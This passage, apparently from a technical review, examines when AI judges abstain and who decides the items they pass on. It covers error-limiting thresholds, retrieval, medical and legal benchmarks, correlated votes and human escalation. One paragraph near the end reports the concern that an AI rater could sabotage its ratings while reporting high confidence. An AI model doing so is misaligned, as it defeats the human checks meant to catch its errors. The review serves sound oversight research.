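| Probability of A when A comes first | Probability of A when A comes second | Average | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
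| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

In the last row, the judge picks the first answer each time, and the system abstains only because of the averaging. The entropy ranks items in the same order as the average's distance from 0.5, so it can't change which verdicts the system accepts first.

To find the threshold, the researchers keep a running total over the labelled items that the judge would accept. Each right verdict subtracts $\alpha$ and each wrong one adds $1 - \alpha$. They choose the threshold that accepts the most items while keeping the total at $-1$ or lower. With an error limit of 10 percent ($\alpha = 0.1$) and 200 accepted items, this rule allows up to 19 errors, compared with 14 under a 90 percent confidence bound.

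The smaller margin comes with a weaker guarantee. Badshah and colleagues guarantee that the error rate among accepted verdicts is at most $\alpha$ on average over many possible sets of labelled items, but not that it will be below $\alpha$ for most of those sets. In their tests with a 10 percent limit, the error rate averaged between 9.7 and 9.9 percent. Individual splits varied around that average, so a sizeable share of them must have been over the limit.

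Even this weaker guarantee doesn't hold in general, because the proof treats the new item as if it had helped to choose the threshold, as the labelled items did. Suppose the error limit is 10 percent, but a judge is wrong on 20 percent of items and its uncertainty scores are pure noise. Whatever the threshold, 20 percent of accepted verdicts will be wrong, which is twice the limit. Yet in about 11 percent of labelled sets, the ten items with the lowest uncertainty will all have correct verdicts, which is enough to pass the test and let the system accept verdicts. The problem should be small if the scores are informative and there are many labelled items, as in the experiments, which used 1,000. An operator with a small labelled set would be safer with a confidence bound.

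The experiments used four open-weight judges and 2,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. The table shows coverage at a 10 percent limit, with the judge's error rate without abstentions in brackets.

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% (27%) | 59% (24%) | 43% (25%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50% (25%) | 89% (15%) | 47% (22%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50% (22%) | 98% (12%) | 55% (22%) |
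| Llama-3.1-70B | 54% (25%) | 94% (13%) | 58% (20%) |

Stricter limits are expensive. At 5 percent, Qwen2.5-7B covered less than 2 percent of MT-Bench, and Llama-3.1-70B about 7 percent.

The researchers report up to 2.4 times the coverage of a simpler method that sets the threshold without a margin and uses the judge's probability from a single order. Adding a margin can't increase coverage, so the gain must come from asking the judge in both orders.

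SCOPE needs the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial providers don't reveal. The researchers also removed all ties from the data, although ties are common in arena votes, so the results don't show what the judge would do with two equally good answers.

### Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain

When a judge is unsure because it lacks a fact, looking the fact up may be better than abstaining. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, built a system that does this for factual questions. The judge sees a question and another model's answer, and decides whether the answer is correct without seeing the reference answer. The system works as follows:

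1. The judge gives a verdict from its own knowledge. If its uncertainty is below a first threshold, the system accepts the verdict.
2. Otherwise the system searches the web for the question and gives the judge the top three results.
3. The judge gives a new verdict. If its uncertainty is now below a second threshold, the system accepts it.
4. Otherwise the system abstains and flags the item for a person.

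The researchers took 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B answered them, and four models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B, judged the answers. The researchers split the questions at random 100 times, each time using half to set the thresholds. They tried every pair of thresholds. Of the pairs whose upper bound on the error rate, at 95 percent confidence, was below the limit, they kept the one with the greatest coverage.

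The bound is valid for any pair of thresholds the operator picks in advance. But with 1,000 labelled items, the search can cover up to a million pairs, and some will look good by luck. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this and also report a corrected bound, which requires much stronger evidence for each pair. The table compares the two bounds for Qwen3-8B, which judged its own answers with a limit of 20 percent.

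| Dataset | Coverage without search | Coverage with search | Coverage with search, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

The main results use the uncorrected thresholds, so the 95 percent guarantee doesn't formally apply to them. The average error rate still stayed within the limit for every combination of judge, answering model and dataset. The correction is also stricter than necessary, since neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same items. But an operator who needs a guarantee can rely only on the last column, where the NQ-Open result is no better than not searching at all. At a 10 percent limit, the correction reduced coverage on PopQA from 87 percent to zero.

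Search results may also matter less than they appear to in the headline figures. In one comparison, the judge received the same second prompt with the search results left blank, and coverage on HotpotQA still rose from 5 to 57 percent, compared with 74 percent when the results were included. Much of the improvement on that dataset therefore came from the new prompt rather than the search results. (The 7 percent given in the paper's text as the best result without search doesn't take this test into account.) Search results made the judge less certain on 14 to 29 percent of items, for instance because sources disagreed or covered only part of the question.

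### An overall limit can hide a bad category

All three methods limit the error rate over the accepted items as a whole, but not for any particular kind of item. Suppose a judge has accepted 1,000 verdicts under a 10 percent limit, 900 on everyday questions and 100 on drug doses. If the 900 are all right, the judge could get every drug-dose verdict wrong and still be within the limit.

| Type of question | Accepted verdicts | Wrong | Error rate |
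|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Drug doses | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 95 | 9.5% |

The system meets its limit, although its verdicts on drug doses are no better than chance. The threshold only removes verdicts with low confidence scores, so the judge could even be highly confident in its verdicts on doses.

An operator can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each important category, but finding enough labelled items is difficult. If questions about drug doses make up 4 percent of a labelled set of 500, there are only 20. Even if the judge got all 20 right, the operator couldn't be 90 percent confident that its error rate on drug doses was below 10 percent. The operator would have to label more dose questions or send them all to a person.

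The limit also doesn't set a minimum share of items that the system must accept. Qwen2.5-7B met a 5 percent limit on MT-Bench while abstaining on 98 percent of items. The limit counts harmless and dangerous mistakes equally.

### Agreement with labels that may be wrong

These methods define an error as a disagreement with a label, so a verdict that repeats a labeller's mistake counts as correct. Suppose a judge disagrees with the labels on 10 percent of accepted comparisons, and 10 percent of the labels on those comparisons are wrong. The judge makes no mistakes if every disagreement falls on a wrong label, but if none does, it is wrong on 20 percent of the comparisons, because it also repeats all the labellers' mistakes. The second case is more likely when the judge and labellers share a weakness, such as a preference for answers that sound confident.

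On matters of taste, there may be no correct label. The Chatbot Arena data contains one user's vote per comparison. Jung and colleagues had three to five other people judge a sample of 600 comparisons. On items the system accepted, an average of 90 percent of these people sided with the majority, compared with 82 percent on items where it abstained. Reassuringly, the items where the system abstained also divided people more. But even on accepted items, a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would disagree with a single user's vote about 10 percent of the time. Demanding much more than 90 percent agreement would therefore mean abstaining on items where the judge had correctly identified what most people prefer.

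The labels in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* came from another AI model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each answer with the reference answer. With Qwen3-14B as the judge and a limit of 15 percent, coverage on NQ-Open was 56 percent under these labels, but zero when an answer had to match the reference word for word to count as correct. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so the AI labels are probably better, but the 15 percent is not a rate of disagreement with people.

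### When the mix of items changes

Each method assumes that future items resemble the labelled ones. In the example with drug doses, the overall error rate depends on the share $w$ of accepted verdicts that concern doses:

$$\text{error rate} = 0.05\,(1 - w) + 0.5\,w.$$

The error rate exceeds 10 percent when $w$ is above 11 percent. If doses make up 30 percent of accepted verdicts, it reaches 18.5 percent, even though the judge is as accurate as before on each type of question. New kinds of items can also make the confidence scores unreliable, so the error rate may be higher than this formula predicts.

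Published tests of such changes are fairly encouraging, but the changes tested were mild. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and then judged answers from a different group. At a target of 85 percent agreement, the system still met the target in 91 percent of splits, although coverage was 55 percent, compared with 63 percent in the main test. But the questions and voters still came from the same website.

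Badshah and colleagues tested whether their thresholds still worked when web search results changed. They kept the questions, answers and judge the same and repeated the searches for two datasets after about three months, by which time many of the top results had changed. The error rate stayed below the limit, and coverage changed by at most 6 points.

A more worrying case for oversight is when a company replaces the model whose answers the judge checks. With search results, Qwen3-8B gave the right verdict on 88 percent of its own answers to PopQA, but on only 77 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. At an error limit of 15 percent, the thresholds set on Qwen3-8B's answers accepted every verdict. If the company kept those thresholds and they also accepted every verdict on Llama's answers, about 23 percent of those verdicts would be wrong. The researchers didn't run this test, but they advise setting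 new thresholds whenever the task, the judge or the model under evaluation changes.

Changes in what users ask are harder to notice because nothing in the system has changed. The coverage rate may not change either, since a judge can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar items. A better check is to have people regularly label a random sample of accepted verdicts, with extra samples from rare but important categories. If the error limit is 10 percent and 30 of 200 newly labelled verdicts are wrong, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the operator should set the threshold again.

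## Do AI judges abstain when they should?

A program can use a confidence threshold to withhold a judge's doubtful verdicts. A simpler method is to add "cannot assess" to the permitted answers and let the judge choose when to give it. This helps only if the judge uses the option at all, uses it on the right items and gives better verdicts on the rest. A judge can meet one condition and fail the others, so each needs its own test.

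### The same option for physicians and AI judges

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender et al., 2026) compared people and AI judges directly. Its benchmark, MedQADE, contains 3,800 questions from flashcards for German medical students. Five AI models answered each question, and ten physicians and nine AI judges marked the answers as correct, incorrect or "abstain". All ten physicians rated 200 of the questions, and two or three rated each of the others. The guidelines allowed raters to abstain only if they lacked the medical expertise to judge an answer confidently.

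The physicians also rated each question's difficulty from 0 (easy) to 2 (hard). The table shows the percentage of answers on which each judge abstained, and the median percentage for the physicians. The last column shows agreement with the physicians' majority on the 200 shared questions, excluding abstentions.

| Judge | Difficulty 0–0.5 | 0.5–1 | 1–1.5 | 1.5–2 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
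| Physicians | 2.68 | 4.73 | 5.97 | 13.74 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 84.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 1.38 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 81.0 |
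| Qwen3-4B | 4.86 | 3.71 | 3.57 | 3.62 | 78.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.26 | 7.65 | 6.99 | 7.50 | 69.2 |

Seven of the nine AI judges abstained on at most 0.51 percent of all answers. The two that agreed best with the physicians never abstained, although Gemini 3 Flash still disagreed with the majority on about one answer in eight. GPT-5 Nano abstained more often as questions got harder, but even on the hardest questions it abstained on only 11 of 800 answers (1.38 percent). The two smallest models abstained far more often, but their rates didn't follow difficulty, and Qwen3-4B abstained most on the easiest questions.

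The physicians' abstention rates don't give developers a clear target either. On the hardest questions, the middle half of the physicians had rates between 7 and 41 percent. Physicians abstained more often on harder questions, but part of that pattern may be circular, since physicians who can't judge an answer will probably call the question hard. They agreed only weakly on which questions were hard.

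The set-up may have discouraged the AI judges from abstaining. Philipp and colleagues ran them at the lowest reasoning settings available. The prompt also told each model to act as a medically knowledgeable person but allowed it to abstain only for lack of medical expertise, so a model that followed the first instruction had little reason to abstain. Philipp and colleagues point out that the low abstention rates don't show how many errors would have been caught if the judges had abstained more.

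### A panel that never answered "not sure"

Stronger models behaved similarly on questions with no right answer. In a wargame, an umpire decides whether a player's action succeeds. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, gave a panel of four models (Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.6) 378 actions from nine computer-run games about a security incident. Each model set a difficulty for the action and stated its confidence, with anything below 0.4 counted as "not sure". The median difficulty and a die roll then decided the outcome.

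None of the 1,511 individual rulings had a confidence below 0.4, the threshold for abstaining. The lowest was 0.56 and the average was 0.76, so the threshold was probably too low for models that rarely state low confidence. A threshold of 0.7 might have produced some abstentions, but nobody knows whether the models would have abstained on the right rulings.

Some rulings were close. When Epstein reran Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as single judges, with the same freedom to set the difficulty and the same die rolls, 16 and 14 percent of outcomes changed, respectively.

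Disagreement within the panel didn't predict which rulings would depart from the game's fixed rules, though Epstein had also expected wide disagreement to mark the fragile rulings. The panel's outcome differed from the one under the fixed rules in 9.1 percent of cases when the four estimates were close together and in 10.5 percent when they were far apart. The correlation between spread and a changed outcome was 0.02. These results don't establish whether spread predicts fragility, because a ruling that departs from the rules isn't necessarily wrong or unstable, and Epstein never ran the whole panel a second time.

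### Removing the evidence

Researchers can test whether a judge abstains on the right items by removing information it needs. Lee, Park and Im (2026) did this in *MM-JudgeBias* with judges that use a 1-to-10 scale to score answers to questions about images. They let three of the judges reply "N/A" when the evidence was insufficient or inconsistent. The table shows how often each of the three did so.

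| Change to the input | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-Critic-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and image removed | 87.3% | 95.6% | 20.1% |
| Question removed | 52.0% | 51.0% | 3.9% |
| Image replaced by a black one | 8.8% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| Image replaced by an unrelated one | 4.0% | 45.1% | 9.4% |
| Question replaced by an unrelated one | 0.0% | 22.6% | 18.6% |
| Harmless changes | 0.0% | 0.5% or less | 0.5% or less |

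Unlike the judges in MedQADE, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL often abstained when everything but the answer was removed, and almost never after harmless changes. But they usually gave a score when only the image was missing. One question in the benchmark is whether a warehouse has a brick or a metal facade, and the answer's reasoning is that large warehouses usually have metal cladding. This sounds plausible, but a judge can't check it without the photograph.

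GPT-5 mini still scored 91 percent of answers when the image was black. Those scores fell, on average, only 12 percent of the way to the minimum, so a 9 would typically become about an 8.

An answer paired with an unrelated question, by contrast, deserves a low score rather than an abstention. GPT-5 mini never abstained in this case and lowered its scores almost to the minimum. It detected these mismatches much more reliably than it detected missing pictures.

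### When the right answer is not among the options

Models that answer questions also have trouble noticing that something is missing. In mid-2025, *AbstentionBench* tested this on twenty datasets. Larger Llama models were no better at abstaining than smaller ones, and training models to reason could make abstention worse. The benchmark measures recall, meaning how often a model abstains when it should, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score.

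Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, a test of newer models. They gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, each in two versions. One version included the right answer, and the other replaced it with another wrong answer. Both versions offered the option to abstain, and all the models ran at high reasoning effort.

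With the right answer present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models did so on 36 to 49 percent of questions and ChatGPT Astra on 63 percent. It is therefore no longer true in general that reasoning models rarely abstain. (Wilcox and colleagues didn't vary the reasoning effort, so they can't say whether reasoning helps or hurts.)

The second weakness has persisted more than the first. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average, and the increase was clearly different from zero for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each.

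A model that doesn't know an Arctic finding has good reason to abstain on both versions, so a small increase in abstention isn't always a failure. Astra abstained most, but was also the most accurate of the eight when it answered. The high rates show only that some models abstain readily, and an operator could easily mistake a 63 percent rate for an ability to detect missing answers.

A legal study comes closer to oversight, because the task is to check what a citation supports. American court opinions often cite an earlier case with a short description of its holding, which is what the court decided. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, removed this description from 5,314 passages and asked ten models to pick the right one from five candidates or answer "none of these". In 1,670 passages, the right holding wasn't among the candidates.

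Six of the models were ordinary language models. The other four were decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The last column of the table, calculated from Demir's figures, includes wrong choices on both kinds of passage.

| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right | Wrong holding, all passages |
|---|---|---|---|
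| *Decision models* | | | |
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% | 18% |
| d1-ultra | 41.0% | 9.5% | 20% |
| pplx-decider | 56.5% | 1.8% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 60.8% | 9.5% | 35% |
| *Ordinary language models* | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 19% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% | 34% |
| Mistral Small | 65.1% | 7.7% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% | 42% |
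| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% | 48% |

Jev abstained on 26.2 percent of the passages that had a right holding, while every ordinary model abstained on less than 8 percent. Yet Jev and Gemini both chose a wrong holding on 18 to 19 percent of all passages, because Jev made more mistakes than Gemini when the right holding was there. Not all decision models are this cautious, and pplx-decider had the fewest unnecessary abstentions of all ten models. The ordinary models used little reasoning in this test, and more reasoning might change their rates.

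### Are the remaining verdicts better?

Even when an AI judge abstains on the right items, its remaining verdicts can be worse as a group. When Lee and colleagues required a score for every item, GPT-5 mini lowered its scores by an average of 22 percent of the distance to the minimum if the question, the image or both were missing. When it could reply "N/A", the drop was only 15 percent among the items it still scored. The other two judges showed the same pattern.

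This makes sense if the judges mostly abstained where they had noticed the damage and would otherwise have given a low score. That would leave them scoring mainly the items where they had missed it. The abstentions help an operator, but the remaining scores on damaged items deserve even less trust than before.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) compared an AI judge's verdicts with the results of real A/B tests, in which a website shows each visitor one of two versions of a page to find out which works better. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells a tool that predicts these results. Gemini 3 Flash looked at screenshots of both versions and voted on the winner 16 to 20 times. The system gave a verdict only if all the votes agreed.

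On 109 tests not used to develop this rule, the system gave 33 verdicts and abstained on the other 76. It was right in 25 of the 33, or 75.8 percent. But the new version, B, had won 31 of those 33 tests, so always naming B would have been right 93.9 percent of the time. All six of the system's verdicts for A were wrong, and it named B in both tests that A had won.

Raw accuracy hides this failure because B wins so often. Dooskin therefore uses Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The unanimity rule's kappa fell from 0.35 in earlier data to −0.10 on the new tests.

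Dooskin calls the new result inconclusive because a firm answer would require about 140 unanimous verdicts. Some evidence supports a looser rule. When the system required only 80 percent of the votes to agree, it gave a verdict on about half of an overlapping set of 330 tests, and its kappa was 0.31 on those with statistically significant results. But 80 percent was one of four thresholds Dooskin compared after the fact, and the plausible range for that kappa is 0.03 to 0.56.

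### Why agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence

Unanimity would be strong evidence if the votes were independent. If 16 independent judges were each right 70 percent of the time, all 16 would be wrong together only about four times in a billion. Copies of one model have the same training and see the same screenshots, so they tend to repeat each other's mistakes. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that $n$ related votes are worth:

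$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Here $\rho$ measures how similar the votes on one item are, from 0 for independent votes to 1 for identical ones. Dooskin found values between 0.34 and 0.51, which makes 16 votes worth only 1.9 to 2.6 independent ones. Adding more votes barely helps, because even at 0.34 an unlimited number would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

Asking a judge again removes random errors, and swapping the order of the options reveals an order bias like the one in Feng and colleagues' judge. Neither corrects a mistaken assumption shared by every copy of the judge. In one A/B test, all 36 votes from two separate panels favoured an interactive sign-up process, but the plain form won. The system's unanimous verdicts matched those of an earlier run on all 31 tests that both runs had decided, but the system did no better than chance.

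Using a different model helps less than one might expect, because models can share assumptions. Verdicts from Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74, but with the real outcomes at only about 0.2. People can share assumptions too. Fifteen experienced practitioners agreed with each other at 0.53 but predicted the outcomes no better than chance.

Judges from different companies also make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 84 most confident errors in rubric grading and checked how three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek had judged the same items. They gave the same wrong answer in 96 percent of cases, when about 50 percent would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these answers may be reasonable readings rather than errors, because the human raters had often disagreed on the same items.

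Agreement between different models can still be useful. Demir tested a rule that accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider gave the same one. Wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of passages, while unnecessary referrals to a person rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. But pplx-decider repeated about half of Gemini's wrong citations. Before relying on agreement, an operator should test the judges on items with known answers to see whether they agree with those answers about as well as they agree with each other.

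### Better prompts, training or outside measurement

Changing the prompt is the simplest remedy. A prompt can make a judge abstain more often, as Kalai and colleagues found when they varied the reward for abstaining, but getting the judge to abstain on the right items is harder. Epstein warns that judges forced to express doubt may comply without adding any information.

Lee and colleagues tried a prompt that made judges inspect the question, image and answer one by one. When the image was missing, GPT-5 mini's scores fell by 37 percent of the possible distance with this prompt, compared with 11 percent without it. But the drop for an unrelated question shrank from 99.5 to 85 percent, and harmless changes affected the scores more. A shorter instruction to check all three parts made LLaVA-Critic less reliable overall. Neither prompt offered "N/A" as an option, so the results show whether a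 judge reacts to missing evidence, not whether it would abstain.

Training can make a model better at choosing which items to abstain on. Before training, the small model Qwen3-8B abstained on 58 percent of the legal passages that had a right holding. After Demir trained it on 10,000 examples with correct answers, this fell to 7 percent. When no holding was right, the model chose one in 38 percent of cases, up from 22 percent. Training therefore made the model answer more often, but it also made it better at telling the two kinds of passage apart. For a randomly chosen pair with one passage of each kind, the chance that the model gave "none" a higher probability on the passage without a right holding rose from 66 to 89 percent. However, Demir removed the right holdings in the same way for training and testing, so the model might still fail to recognise other kinds of missing evidence.

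Whether a model abstains also depends on the reward used in training. Under TruthRL's scoring, when abstaining earns nothing, a model gains by answering any question it has more than a 50 percent chance of getting right. *TIAR* (2026) proposes varying the reward for abstaining with the model's success on each question, from 1 point if all its attempts fail to −1 if they all succeed. This gives a stronger signal on very easy and very hard questions, but the break-even point is still 50 percent, which is too low for an operator who needs verdicts that are 90 percent reliable.

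If confidence is measured outside the judge, the operator can adjust the judge's caution without retraining it. For example, pplx-decider correctly answered "none" on 43.5 percent of the passages that had no right holding. Demir could raise that figure to 57.7 percent by lowering the probability required for a "none" answer, but unnecessary abstentions rose from 1.8 to 4.2 percent. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a separate confidence estimate also usually worked better than training a model to abstain.

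A confidence score can't reveal an error that the judge makes confidently. In MedQADE, four of the five models that judged their own answers marked them correct 8 to 16 points more often than judges from other model families did. Asking such a judge again would probably produce the same favourable verdict.

For most operators, the best place to start is outside measurement combined with a test of the judge on damaged items. Operators can give the judge some items twice, once intact and once with essential evidence removed, and compare the abstention rates. This needs no human labels, because they know what is missing. If the judge keeps scoring answers about images it hasn't received, a program should check that the image is there before asking for a verdict.

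## Who decides the cases that an AI judge passes on

When an AI judge abstains, the operator usually passes the item to a person or a stronger model. This only improves the result if the next judge is better on the items passed on, which is not the same as being better on average. Let $d$ be the share of items passed on, $a$ the first judge's accuracy on those items and $b$ the next judge's accuracy on them. Escalation then changes overall accuracy by

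$$d\,(b - a).$$

The next judge's accuracy on all the other items doesn't appear in the formula.

### The Google DeepMind fact-checking study

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people and an AI rater check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater made up to 50 attempts per sentence, each time searching the web, quoting evidence and giving a verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with the most common verdict. The human raters were 475 people from Prolific who were not selected for fact-checking skill. Each sentence got 5.5 human ratings on average, and the majority decided the human verdict.

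| Sentences | Number | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| AI confidence of 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| AI confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |

The last row can be calculated from the other two. The AI was right on about 1,682 of the 1,918 sentences, including 169 of the 280 doubtful ones, so it was right on 1,513 of the 1,638 it was surer about. If people decide the 280, they add about 200 correct verdicts, for a total of 1,713, or 89.3 percent. The formula gives the same gain, since 14.6 percent of the sentences times 10.8 points is 1.6 points. An operator who compared only the averages in the first row would have concluded that using people would not improve the results.

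The gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new sentences. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave one of the best totals on these same sentences, not on a separate set.

The study also reveals little about what people do when they can't tell either. Raters could answer "Can't confidently assess" but were told to try to avoid it, and the analysis counted that answer as an error. A tied vote counted as "Inaccurate". Some of the 29 percent of errors on the doubtful sentences may therefore be abstentions or ties.

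### Reviewers correct some verdicts and spoil others

Cost calculations for escalation can overestimate the reviewer's accuracy. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, the cost rule assumes that a person will catch every wrong AI verdict sent to them. That did not hold in Jain and colleagues' second round of experiments, where a single unaided rater was right on 61.5 percent of the doubtful sentences that the AI had got wrong and 71.3 percent of those it had got right. Over all 280 sentences, such a rater would correct about 68 of the AI's mistakes and replace about 49 of its correct verdicts with wrong ones, for a net gain of only 19.

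The researchers then showed other groups of raters different parts of the AI's work. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. The 45 percent is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
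| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and labels | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's labels and reasoning followed them too often. They did very well when the AI was right, but worse than people with no help when it was wrong. Showing them the AI's confidence as well didn't prevent this. Raters who saw only the evidence didn't have this problem. Unexpectedly, the evidence led them to overturn 14 fewer of the AI's correct verdicts but to correct only about three more of its mistakes.

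When the researchers collected enough ratings for majority votes, people with the evidence were right on 84.5 percent of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3 percent. Part of this improvement probably came from practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a third round, practised raters reached an overall accuracy of 90.3 percent without help and 90.5 percent with the evidence, so the benefit of the evidence had almost disappeared. Showing them the AI's labels and confidence lowered the accuracy of single raters on the doubtful sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent.

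An operator can therefore give reviewers the evidence and hide the AI's verdict without losing accuracy, but shouldn't expect a lasting gain. Whether the evidence saves time depends on the task. Every form of help slowed down Jain and colleagues' raters, but in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant that supplied citations made reviewers of court cases 26 percent faster and 5.3 points more accurate.

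### When the AI judge is better on the doubtful items too

The AI rater in the DeepMind study was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model now. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, repeated the comparison with a newer model, GPT-5-mini, and harder questions, including ones on expert science, long documents and detecting deception. On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9 percent of the time, and the majority answer from people was right 49.9 percent of the time. Where the AI was least confident, it was still right more often than people, 37.7 percent to 28.4 percent. Passing all of those questions to people would have lowered accuracy on them by 9 points.

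Tuning the routing thresholds for each group of questions raised overall accuracy to 69.3 percent, a gain of about four questions. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 percent of the questions, so a perfect router would have reached 77.8 percent. But the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so the router couldn't use the AI's confidence to identify those questions.

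Even with help, people did little better than the AI on the low-confidence questions. Those who saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, scored 38.3 percent, a lead of less than one question out of 122. The help raised their scores by 17 points where the AI was right and by 5 points where it was wrong, though the 5-point gain could be due to chance.

These participants were not specialists, and a chemist would do better on the chemistry questions. The result shows that people in general are no longer a safe choice as the next judge, but an operator may still find the right person for a particular kind of item. Claims that AI judges have overtaken people on disputed items also need checking. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined AI judges of software documentation and found that their apparent lead on such items could come from how the items were selected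 or from an unequal comparison. For example, an AI judge has an easier target if its verdicts are compared with the pooled label of several people while a person's are compared with one other person's. With matched comparisons, people were ahead overall on all three benchmarks.

But if a fair test shows that the AI is better than people on the doubtful items too, giving people the final say lowers accuracy. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people trying to detect lies with the help of a model that was right 90 percent of the time were right only 76 percent of the time. An operator whose AI is better on the doubtful items should keep the AI's verdict or pass the item to a stronger model.

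Jain and colleagues argue for keeping people involved even then, because people define the right answer on questions of what people want, and because an AI rater might one day sabotage the ratings. These are good reasons to have people write the criteria and check random samples of verdicts, but not to send them the items with the lowest AI confidence, since a judge that was sabotaging its ratings could report high confidence.

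### A stronger model as the next judge

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested escalation from one AI judge to another. The first judge was Jev, the cautious decision model in Demir's legal test, and the second was GPT-6 Astra, which costs about 277 times as much per verdict. The system escalated 31 percent of 1,610 pairs of answers to GPT-6 Astra. It was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41 percent as much.

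Jev is less accurate than GPT-6 overall, but where Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, the two were almost equal, at 94.7 and 94.4 percent. GPT-6 was more accurate on the remaining items, such as difficult mathematics and code, so those were the ones worth paying GPT-6 to judge. On two new task sets that were harder for Jev, the system had to escalate 74 percent of pairs to match GPT-6's accuracy, which saved only a quarter of the cost.

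Escalating cases to another model can't help with those the first judge decides itself. Jev's confidence was a less reliable guide to whether it was right when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one. A second model may also repeat the first one's mistakes. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, three language models repeated Jev's most confident errors.

### Learning to defer

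A confidence threshold takes only the first judge into account. Learning to defer is a branch of machine-learning research that considers both. It trains a gate to send each item to the AI or to a person, using past items with known answers. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, give the usual training objective. If $g(x)$ is the probability that the gate leaves item $x$ to the AI, training minimizes the expected value of

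$$g(x)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{AI wrong}] + (1 - g(x))\,\mathbb{1}[\text{person wrong}],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The best gate sends each item to whichever of the two is more likely to be right about it.

| Item | AI right | Reviewer right | Threshold of 80% | Best gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure mathematics | 60% | 50% | Reviewer | AI |
| Local slang | 85% | 97% | AI | Reviewer |

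A threshold of 80 percent assigns both of these made-up items wrongly. The AI passes the mathematics item to the reviewer because it is unsure, although the reviewer knows even less. It decides the slang item itself because it is fairly sure, although the reviewer would almost certainly be right.

The better gate needs more data because the operator has to know how accurate the reviewers are on each kind of item. To measure this, the operator must have them judge many items that the AI would normally decide itself. Most methods also assume that a reviewer's accuracy never changes, but the accuracy of single DeepMind raters rose from 75.1 to 82.7 percent between the first and third rounds.

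### Mammograms with a referral option

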